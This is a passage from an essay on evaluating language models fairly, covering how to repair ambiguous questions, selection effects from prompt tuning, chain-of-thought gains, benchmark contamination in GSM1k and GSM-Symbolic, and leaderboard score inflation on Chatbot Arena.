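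A fair test of the prediction would therefore need many new questions written from the recipe, without first checking which ones the model gets wrong. If GPT-4 had answered 90 out of 100 correctly, with one run each, its success rate on such questions would probably be between 82% and 95%, so it could be above or below 90%. By the exact binomial method, 96 or more correct answers would show that the rate is above 90%, and 83 or fewer would show that it is below. Commenters later tested several other predictions from the thread on GPT-4, but nobody posted a test of this one.

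The questions would also need different correct answers. The intended answer is "yes" for both the bear and the job candidates, and a program that always says "yes" would score 100% on a set of such questions. The predictor also predicted, more tentatively, that GPT-4 would not manage both to answer such questions logically and to give good advice on them. Testing for both is a good solution, because a model then has to say that patting the bear is possible under one instruction and advise against it under the other.

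### Repairing a question or changing the task

A month after the exchange, OpenAI's guide for developers, *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022), discussed whether to respond to a GPT-3 failure by looking for a better prompt, training the model on thousands of examples, or assuming that it is incapable. The guide's answer was "it depends". In the grizzly bear exchange, the right response depends first on whether the question was clear.

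An ambiguous question leaves the reader unsure what the tester is asking. A repair should settle that and do nothing else, so a reader who had already understood the question correctly should find the new wording no easier. To apply this rule, the tester has to write down the intended meaning and the correct answer before seeing the model's answers. A rewording then counts as a repair if it

- rules out another meaning that a sensible reader could have chosen,
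- keeps the intended answer and the difficulty that the question was meant to test, and
- gives no help to someone who had understood the original.

A rewording that does help such a reader is a hint. One that changes the intended answer or removes the difficulty is a new task. The rule gives these verdicts on the rewordings in the grizzly exchange, including two that commenters suggested but for which nobody reported results:

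| Rewording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it possible to" in place of "Can you" | Repair | It rules out "Is it wise?" and "Is it allowed?", and the answer is still yes |
| Consider only logical possibility | Repair for the bear and the job candidates | The answers stay the same, but those to other questions may change |
| Put the questions in a different order | Paraphrase | No meaning changes |
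| Read the questions literally and ignore feasibility | Hint for the bear | A reader wondering whether anyone could get close enough learns to disregard that |

The "logical possibility" instruction would cause problems in a larger set of questions, because logic rules out very little. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, gives the example of speaking Finnish. He can't speak it because he never learnt it, but there is no logical contradiction in someone speaking a language they never learnt. The instruction therefore changes the correct answer to "Can you speak a language you have never learnt?" from no to yes. A safer wording would be "Is it possible in practice, whether or not it is wise or legal?"

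Neither wording removes the ambiguity in the question about correlation, which comes from the word "infer". If "infer" means drawing a conclusion, people infer causation from correlation all the time, but if it means drawing a justified conclusion, correlation alone is not enough. The predictor would have had to choose a meaning before counting any answer as wrong.

Applying the rule to a similar dispute in the thread reveals a real change of task. One commenter expected GPT-4 to miss an odd detail in an otherwise ordinary text, such as a friendly review of a café that is "entirely full of bees". Someone tried this on GPT-3 but named the café "Bees and Tea", which gave the bees an innocent explanation. The commenter asked for a neutral name, and none of GPT-3's next three reviews mentioned bees.

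Another commenter objected that the line reads like a joke, and offered a one-star review in which a nest falls from the rafters and a child goes to the emergency room. The objection was fair, and the proposer largely accepted it. But the new review is entirely about bees, so it no longer tests whether a model notices one odd detail. A better fix would have been to keep the friendly review and add only that the bees were real.

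Testers also have to look for ambiguity in the questions that the model got right. Almost any question has a second meaning if someone looks hard enough, and a tester who looks only after failures will raise the score even when every rewording is justified. Scott Alexander's objection to the word "now" in the question about the lost keys was reasonable, but he looked for it because GPT-3 had failed.

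## Choosing a prompt on some questions and testing it on others

A tester can also raise a model's score by trying several prompts and reporting the best one. This works even if all the prompts are equally good, because some will score higher than others by chance. This selection effect can make a program that guesses look capable, but testers can calculate its size and mostly avoid it.

### How much luck a best score contains

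Suppose someone answers a yes/no question by flipping a coin and gets five independent tries. All five are wrong with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 97%. A tester who rewords a yes/no question up to five times and stops at the first right answer can therefore get one from a model that lacks the capability being tested.

The effect is smaller for a test with many questions. Suppose a tester tries *k* prompts on *n* questions and every prompt has the same true accuracy *p*. The scores will still differ by luck, and the best of them will on average be about

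$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the typical size of the luck in one score. The factor $c_k$ grows slowly with the number of prompts, from about 1.2 for five to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty. If the true accuracy is 50%, the expected best scores are these:

| Prompts tried | 20 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 63% | 56% | 53% |
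| 10 | 67% | 58% | 53% |
| 50 | 75% | 61% | 55% |

These figures assume that the prompts succeed and fail independently. Real prompts often get the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller.

Some prompts really are better than others, so the winner usually owes its lead partly to quality and partly to luck. Suppose the true accuracies of the prompts vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 20 questions, luck has a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The share of the winner's lead over the average prompt that is real will then typically be

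$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 11.2^2} \approx \frac{1}{6}$$

On 500 questions, the standard deviation of luck drops to 2.2 points and the real share rises to about five-sixths.

To measure a prompt's true accuracy, a tester can divide the questions at random before trying any prompts, choose a prompt using one part, and then run only that prompt on the other. The held-out questions played no role in the choice, so the prompt's good luck on the first part doesn't carry over to them. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, the best scorer may get about 67% on the first 20 questions, but it will average 50% on new ones.

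Held-out questions become less useful as a test when they are reused. A tester who sees the held-out score, adjusts the prompt and tests again is now using those questions to choose the prompt. Sabeti did this on a small scale with his question about hard drives.

### When one success is enough

Selection matters less when the answer is hard to guess. If each try has a probability *g* of being right by luck, the probability of at least one lucky success in *k* tries is $1-(1-g)^k$. If the answer is a whole number between one and a million, with every number equally likely, a thousand tries have only a 0.1% chance of producing a lucky success.

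The form of a question affects how easy it is to guess the answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms. With its reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 78% on the multiple-choice version, 79% on a yes/no version that asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and 53% when it had to produce the number itself. Guessing could explain most of that drop, since a model that got 58% of the answers right without guessing and guessed at random on the rest would score 79% on the yes/no version. But a proposed answer also gives the model something to check, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

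Someone also has to recognize the right answer when it appears. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) reports that a small Llama model solved 59% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on a single run. The figure rose to 97% when a problem counted as solved if any of 128 runs got it right. The researchers could count those successes because they had the answers, but a person without the answers would have 128 attempts at each problem and no sure way to tell which were right.

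A computer-checked proof avoids both difficulties. A person states the theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a program checks every step. Random text has almost no chance of passing, and the check doesn't require a proof known in advance. If 999 attempts fail and the thousandth passes, the thousandth is still a valid proof. Factoring a large number is similar, because anyone can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. The tester only has to make sure that the prompt didn't contain the solution. Even then, a success shows that the model can solve the problem only in the weakest sense of "can".

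The reworded grape-juice question had both difficulties, since it offered only two options and only someone who already knew the answer could recognize it.

### Picking a prompt with five examples

To choose a good prompt, a user needs some questions with known answers on which to compare the candidates. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how well this works with only five such questions. They used nine models, ranging from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion.

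In the main task, a model had to retrieve facts by completing sentences like "The birthplace of Dante was". The facts covered 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace. Lucky guesses were rare because the model had to rank the right word first among about 20,000 candidates, and the researchers left out items whose names revealed the answer. Each relation had about 12 wordings on average. A person wrote one, and the others came from Wikipedia or from translating a wording into another language and back.

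The same five solved examples went into the prompt and served to choose the wording. Perez and colleagues tried two standard methods of choosing:

- **Cross-validation.** They put four examples in the prompt and measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer of the fifth. They repeated this with each example left out in turn, and chose the wording that made the right answers most probable overall.
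- **Minimum description length.** The idea comes from data compression, where items that are easy to predict from earlier ones take less space to store. The model predicted the first answer with no examples, the second after seeing one example, and so on. They chose the wording with the best predictions over the whole sequence.

Both methods used probabilities because counting right answers among five examples would have produced many ties. The order of examples can also affect a model's answers, so Perez and colleagues averaged over all 120 orders. They then measured accuracy on other examples of the same relation.

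On average, the chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

Those figures make the two methods look slightly worse than they are. Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its accuracy on the test questions, 120 for each relation. Choosing the top scorer this way tends to inflate its score, so some of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck that no method could have predicted.

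The comparison with the average wording does not have this problem, and its results are also discouraging. For most model sizes, the wording that cross-validation chose beat the average only about 56% of the time. Choosing a wording had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%, and with the largest model it lowered accuracy by 40% in one case out of twenty. Three other language tasks, with only three or four wordings each, gave similar results.

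Perez and colleagues expected more examples to help with choosing a prompt, but increasing the number to 40 brought no consistent improvement in the models they tried, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters. This is surprising, since luck should affect the choice less when there are more examples. One possible reason is that the extra examples also went into the prompt, where they may have made the wording matter less, and smaller real differences between prompts are harder to detect.

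Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by choosing prompts on much larger sets of labelled questions, but they described the result as learning from a few examples or none. OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, had done well on the image collection ImageNet, supposedly without using examples from it. Perez and colleagues found in the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned the wording of its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers had reported a 5% gain from tuning prompts.

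If the tester chose the prompt on some questions and tested it on others, the score accurately measures how well the model does with that prompt. But a user with five examples would probably not have found the prompt, and so could not expect the same result. Perez and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report every prompt they considered, count the examples they used to choose one, and ideally run the final test only once.

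### "Let's think step by step"

Some rewordings work on so many new questions that luck can't explain the improvement. In an early example, Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on translation from French to English. Their simplest prompt contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. With a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion parameters, this prompt scored 33.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The old prompt format scored 18.7 without solved examples and 27.9 with ten. The new prompt contained no English translation of any French word, so GPT-3 must have learned the vocabulary in training. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a prompt often locates a task the model has already learned.

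They also suggested asking the model to split a problem into steps, but did not measure the effect on a large test. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, using the phrase "Let's think step by step." They placed the phrase after the question, let text-davinci-002 write its reasoning at temperature zero, and then added a request for the final answer. With the plain prompt, they asked for the answer immediately.

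They ran both versions on 12 sets of questions, using two ways of requesting the answer. One was specific to the question type, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the other was simply "The answer is". Eight of the sets gave these scores:

| Questions | Specific request: plain | Specific request: step by step | "The answer is": plain | "The answer is": step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
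| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic stories) | 58.8% | 62.1% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| AddSub (easy sums) | 72.2% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% | 67.5% | 33.6% | 61.8% |
| Coin flips (yes/no) | 12.8% | 91.4% | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, general knowledge) | 12.7% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
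| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 68.8% | 64.6% | 72.6% | 64.0% |

The phrase greatly improved scores on multi-step arithmetic and keeping track of coin flips, but it did nothing for easy sums and lowered the score on common sense. The table's gain on StrategyQA, from 13% to 55%, is misleading. Guessing would score around 50% on its yes/no questions, so the plain prompt must have been spoiling the answers in some way. With "The answer is", the plain prompt scored 54% and the phrase added nothing.

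Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 openings on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest, at 78.7%. Choosing the best of 16 prompts can inflate the score, but on 600 problems it can't produce a gain this large. If all 16 had a true accuracy of 17.7%, the best would score about 20.5%. The other prompts' scores are also evidence that the gain is real. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Luck could easily explain the lead over the runner-up, the single word "First," which scored 77.3%.

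The same phrase also raised the scores of another company's model, Google's PaLM, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. It had little effect on small models.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for a better phrase. The best one it found was a longer request to work through the problem in steps to be sure of the answer. It raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0% and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. The sets have 600 and 1,319 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. We can be much more confident that writing steps helped than that either phrase is the best way to ask for them.

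### Why writing the steps helped

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already reported similar gains from worked examples. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only a final answer, but when the example included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

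The written steps help because the model continues from its own text. Once it has written "3", it only has to add 6. Without that step, it has to produce the first token of the answer directly from the question.

Kojima and colleagues later tested text-davinci-002 on GSM8K with eight examples in the prompt. It scored 15.6% when the examples didn't include steps and 48.7% when they did. The examples with steps were a stronger hint than their own phrase because they demonstrated how to solve similar problems, but neither prompt gave the model any facts about the new problems.

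To find out which part of the examples mattered, Wei and colleagues changed what the model wrote before its answer. The score was about the same as without steps when the model wrote only dots, one for each character in the necessary equation, and when it gave its reasoning after the answer. Writing only the equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K. So the model needed to write useful intermediate results before answering, not just more text.

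They also checked whether the model was reaching correct answers by luck. In 50 randomly chosen GSM8K answers that Google's LaMDA model got right, the written reasoning was correct in all but two. Versions of the examples written by three people all beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin, so the improvement did not depend on one particular wording.

The coin-flip and last-letter tests by Wei and colleagues are weaker evidence of reasoning. In the letter task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the examples showed exactly how to do it. The researchers acknowledged that the model only had to repeat the same steps with new names, so they also tested names with more words than those in the examples. Large models shown examples with written steps still solved many of these, while ordinary prompting failed.

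Examples with worked steps also changed the results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that researchers picked because earlier models had done badly on them. One task, Web of Lies, requires the model to follow a chain of statements about who is lying. When the examples had no steps, PaLM scored about 50%, which is chance, at every size. When they included steps, its score rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%. A tester who used only the prompt without steps would have concluded that larger models were no better at the task than smaller ones.

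Wei and colleagues inferred that ordinary prompting gives only "a lower bound" on what a model can do. These results justify that conclusion better than a single question answered correctly after rewording would, because the improvement appeared on hundreds of questions that nobody had used to write the examples.

However, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that prompting for steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. Their paper, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the largest gain on any set with all models combined was 2.78 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Scores hardly changed even when the prompt led a model to write out steps it had not written before.

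### What the phrase adds to newer models

By 2024, developers had begun training models to write out steps without being asked. OpenAI rewarded its o1 models for successful attempts, which trained them to reason at length before answering. According to *Exstill* (2026), every frontier model now reasons, and the strongest models with downloadable weights do so by default. Users can often set the amount of reasoning instead of asking for it in the prompt.

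Lei and colleagues tested what remains of the old effect when this reasoning is switched off or set to a minimum. They gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems without options. Without being asked for steps, the models wrote out some reasoning in 99.7% of their answers to the mathematics problems, so adding "Think step by step" could make little difference there. They did so in only 5% of their answers to yes/no questions, and adding the phrase often made them write out steps again. But GPT-5.4 still mostly gave bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

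A tester can now lower a model's score by preventing the reasoning steps. When Lei and colleagues told the models to answer without any reasoning, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by about 15 points on average in the five models whose reasoning could be switched off completely. Accuracy on yes/no questions hardly changed. In a stricter test on four of the models, they started the reply with "The answer is" and let the model continue. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 84% to 33%. The plain prompt that Kojima and colleagues used in 2022 forced an immediate answer in much the same way, so some of the old failures may also have happened because the models had to answer too soon.

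The advice on prompting reasoning models is mixed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) follows official guidance for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ by adding "Please reason step by step" to mathematics questions. But *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites tests in cognitive psychology where such instructions significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. It still recommends telling models to "think hard", because some systems automatically adjust how long they reason and tend to get a counting task wrong when they reason only briefly. That advice rests on a few trials, but the problem it raises for testers is real, because two wordings can lead the same system to reason for very different lengths of time on the same question.

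### When the model rewords the question itself

A person who rewords a question usually knows the answer, so the new wording may hint at it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, removed this problem by having GPT-4 rephrase and expand each question and then answer it, all in one reply. They did not tell the model the answer or pick the best of several attempts.

GPT-4's average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65% to 90%. Four other versions of the instruction gave averages between 87% and 89%, so the result did not depend on one lucky phrase. The gains differed greatly between tasks:

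| Task | Original question | After GPT-4's own rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54% | 93% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58% | 84% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 75% | 99% |
| Join the last letters of four words | 21% | 87% |
| Common-sense multiple choice | 84% | 85% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gains to removing ambiguity that people don't notice. When they asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, GPT-4 called August odd, and its explanations showed that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Rewording the question to remove that ambiguity is a repair in the same sense as for the grizzly question, though here GPT-4 wrote the rewording itself.

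They also suggest that a larger gain indicates a worse question, which is less convincing. "Take the last letters of the words" is clear, yet GPT-4 improved the most on that task. It probably benefited from writing more before it answered, as in step-by-step prompting. They report that their method beat step-by-step prompting on a puzzle about Chinese idioms, but the scores were so close that the differences could easily be luck. GPT-4 got 37 of 105 right with their method, 33 with the step-by-step phrase and 34 with the original question.

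GPT-4 deserves credit for the success much more clearly than it would if a person had reworded each question after seeing GPT-4 fail. The person contributed one general instruction, which applied equally to the questions GPT-4 already got right. Anyone can use the same instruction on a question whose answer nobody knows. If a tester asked for ten rewordings and kept the one that led to the right answer, the selection effect would return, even though GPT-4 wrote them all.

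When one model rewords a question and another answers it, it is harder to tell which model's capability a correct answer shows. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4's rewordings to Vicuna, a much weaker model. Vicuna did only slightly better with these than with its own rewordings, rising from 58% to 62% on questions about even days and from 5% to 10% on joining the last letters of two words. GPT-4 scored 99% on the letter task after rewording the questions for itself. Vicuna was given equally clear questions, so its remaining failures are hard to blame on the wording.

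## When the test questions are already known to the developer

Just as a tester can fit a prompt to a few questions, a developer can fit a whole model to them, sometimes without meaning to. Developers train language models on text collected from the internet, so a test question published online, perhaps with the right answer, may end up in a later model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. If the later model answers correctly, it may have worked out the answer or may be repeating one from its training, and rewording the question often won't show which.

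A better check is to ask new questions of the same kind and difficulty. An informal attempt at this started a dispute on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog in March 2022.

### Gary Smith's questions

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, had published some of GPT-3's bad answers that January. He had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. GPT-3 answered yes twice, no once, and once that it depended on whether he had a TV.

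Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022) reports that Smith tried again on March 18. This time GPT-3 answered twice, in the same words, that it was not safe. It also gave a single sensible answer to a question about Donald Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang, after giving eight silly answers to that question earlier. For Marcus and Davis's story about the wide table, its solution was now to serve dinner in the dining room instead of sawing the door in half.

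GPT-3 still gave bad answers to new questions. It answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are much larger than cats, and it did not choose between a match and a bat for starting a campfire. Smith told one of his sons that OpenAI's staff would soon fix these answers. The next day, GPT-3 chose the match and answered that a box is easier to catch because it doesn't move. But when Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, it answered that this depended on the wood and the weather.

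OpenAI had written that about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Smith inferred that the contractors were correcting answers by hand. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the claim on his blog, and his readers disputed it.

Some readers thought that Smith had been fooled by random sampling. One asked the campfire question several times and got answers ranging from "a match" to either a match or a bat. Smith replied that he had repeatedly received one answer on March 18 and repeatedly received a different one on March 19. Sampling from an unchanged model would rarely produce that pattern.

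Another reader ran Smith's questions on two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the same time. The answers from March 18 matched those of the older version, text-davinci-001, and the answers from March 19 matched those of text-davinci-002. OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire copywriters to edit answers. Smith then said he had been mistaken, although the overnight change still puzzled him. Gelman gave his post a milder title.

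The change of version best explains the overnight improvement, because other people could reproduce both sets of answers. OpenAI may still have trained the newer version on published failures, which would not require anyone to edit answers by hand. Gwern Branwen, who joined the discussion, thought that OpenAI could afford to retrain GPT-3 lightly every week or even every day. He added that someone might have read Smith's article, tried the questions and flagged the bad answers. He thought this was good because the training seemed to improve answers to other questions too.

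Smith's new questions could not settle the matter, because he had looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail and did not report how many he tried. He was therefore comparing old questions with a selection of new failures, much as Marcus and Davis had kept only the questions that AI Dungeon got wrong. In *The LLM Deep Fake* (Mind Matters, June 2023), Smith himself called language models "far more impressive" than a year earlier. To find out how much of such an improvement comes from known questions, someone has to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and keep them all, whatever the model answers.

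### New problems for an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write similar problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. One of the new problems is to find the price per share at which Lee would make $24 on six shares that cost $40 each.

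The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality check, they removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. They called the remaining 1,205 problems GSM1k.

The researchers also tested whether the GSM1k problems were comparable to those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a model's lower score on it.

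The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new set. Even the models with large drops could do more than recall memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen before.

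Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorization. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K problems, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned the text higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, but these models showed almost no drop. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops although it did not assign the text an especially high probability.

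A developer can fit a model to a test without training on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems resembling GSM8K, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Choosing a version this way is the same mistake as choosing a prompt by its score on the questions later used to report its accuracy.

A secret test also stays secret for only a limited time. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies that run those models. The researchers also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Confirming a high score from a model trained after publication would require another new set.

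### Old problems with new names and numbers

Scale AI spent about $180,000 writing and checking over a thousand problems by hand. A cheaper method is to turn each old problem into a template and have a program fill in new names and numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with 100 GSM8K problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They generated 50 versions of each problem and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. Every prompt included eight worked examples and "Let's think step by step."

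Changing only the names had little effect on average scores. This does not rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized the answer would still be right. Changing the numbers is a better test because it changes the answer. Harding and Sharadin proposed the same check for 23 + 34.

In a further set, they added a clause that looked relevant but should not affect the answer. In one problem Oliver picks kiwis on three days, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Some of the 2024 scores were:

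| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

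Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. They thought contamination might explain why 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems. The evidence for a drop after adding a clause is much stronger than the evidence for a drop after changing names and numbers, so the two kinds of change need to be treated separately.

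### Were the drops real?

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much a model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined these results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). If every problem were equally hard, the scores of a model with a 79% success rate would have a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone, which is more than the 3 points observed for Gemma 2 9B.

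When tested individually, only three models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed weak evidence of a decline.

Two of those four differences may come from a mistake in the published scores. They are the drop for the base model of Gemma 7B, from 50% to 25.6%, and the rise for the base model of Llama 3 8B, from 61% to 74.6%. Each base model's score on the new versions of the questions is identical, to the decimal, to the score of its instruction-trained counterpart. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so someone probably copied the scores from one row to another.

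Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. Their statistical test had found significant drops for most models, but it treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. A score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in performance is concerning.

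That is a reasonable standard if "can" means success in every version, but it doesn't show what causes the failures. A model might remember the original solution, or it might understand the problem and make arithmetic mistakes.

The new versions contained larger numbers. One original problem had a total of 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through mistakes in addition and subtraction, close to its overall drop of 5.9, but they based this estimate on a single template. Mirzadeh and colleagues responded that 98.9% of the equations Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes three equations, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8.

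Długosz and colleagues found significant changes in only 8 of 20 models. They also confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set, and once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four other formats, and for five of the eight models the change was not significant with any of these formats.

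Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote short programs and a computer did the calculations, which suggests that its main problem was arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The original suspicion may be right about a few models, but the scores don't support a conclusion about language models in general.

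### The irrelevant clauses and newer models

The statistical objections do not apply to the results with irrelevant clauses, because adding those clauses lowered every model's score by far more than chance could explain. Most models did not return to their earlier scores even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem.

The wording of the clauses is a more serious concern. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader may reasonably try to use it. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The "if" gives the reader a reason to leave out the donated items, as o1-preview and o1-mini did.

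Other failures are harder to excuse. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now, but the model o1-preview calculated the total at last year's prices.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores dropped about as much with these clauses as they had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it rejected a remark that a referee had later changed three of a player's baskets from three points to two. On the remaining problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

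With only 117 problems, the test could have missed a loss of a few points, but not a loss of 30 points. The filter is a bigger weakness than the sample size, because a clause that one model wrongly uses may also look relevant to the model doing the filtering, which would then remove the problems that cause failures. Opus 4.6 kept more of the clauses (36%), and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Having people solve the problems would be a stronger check, since a clause that misleads most careful people is a fault in the question.

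The same snapshot of GPT-4o was run on both tests. Its score dropped by about 32 points in 2024 but by almost nothing once the doubtful clauses were removed. Much of the original drop may have come from ambiguity, although nobody can confirm this without the original clauses. The results give no sign that a harmless extra clause still makes the newer models fail at school mathematics in English.

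Results may differ in other languages. MGSM-Pro, described on Mila's *Kosei Uemura* page, applies the same method to problems in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little training text.

### Testing many models and publishing one

New questions prevent a model from repeating memorized answers, but they do not stop a developer from testing many models and publishing the best result. The website Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions because visitors type whatever they like. They see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

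In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models on the site and choose which score to make public. They counted 27 that Meta tested in the months before it released Llama 4. As with prompts, the best of 27 scores will usually be too high. To see how much luck mattered, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

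Frequent testing also shows a company what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. In an experiment, they trained one model without data from the site and another on a mixture that was 70% such data. On a related set of questions, the first model won 23.5% of comparisons and the second won 49.9%. The second model's training data included questions very similar to the test questions, but not the test questions themselves.

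The site's operators replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that a company was not treated unfairly just because another chose to run more tests. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use, and they disputed some of the paper's figures and simulations. Their reply addresses fairness between companies better than inflated scores. If every company tested 27 versions and published the best, the competition would be fairer, but the scores would still be too high. The operators could correct this by ranking each released model only on votes cast after the company had chosen it.

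## Theory-of-mind stories altered until the model fails

Changing a question can show that a model has learned only a familiar pattern. But a tester who keeps changing it until the model fails also has a selection problem, because almost any model will eventually fail. This became an issue in 2023, when researchers disagreed about whether GPT models had theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

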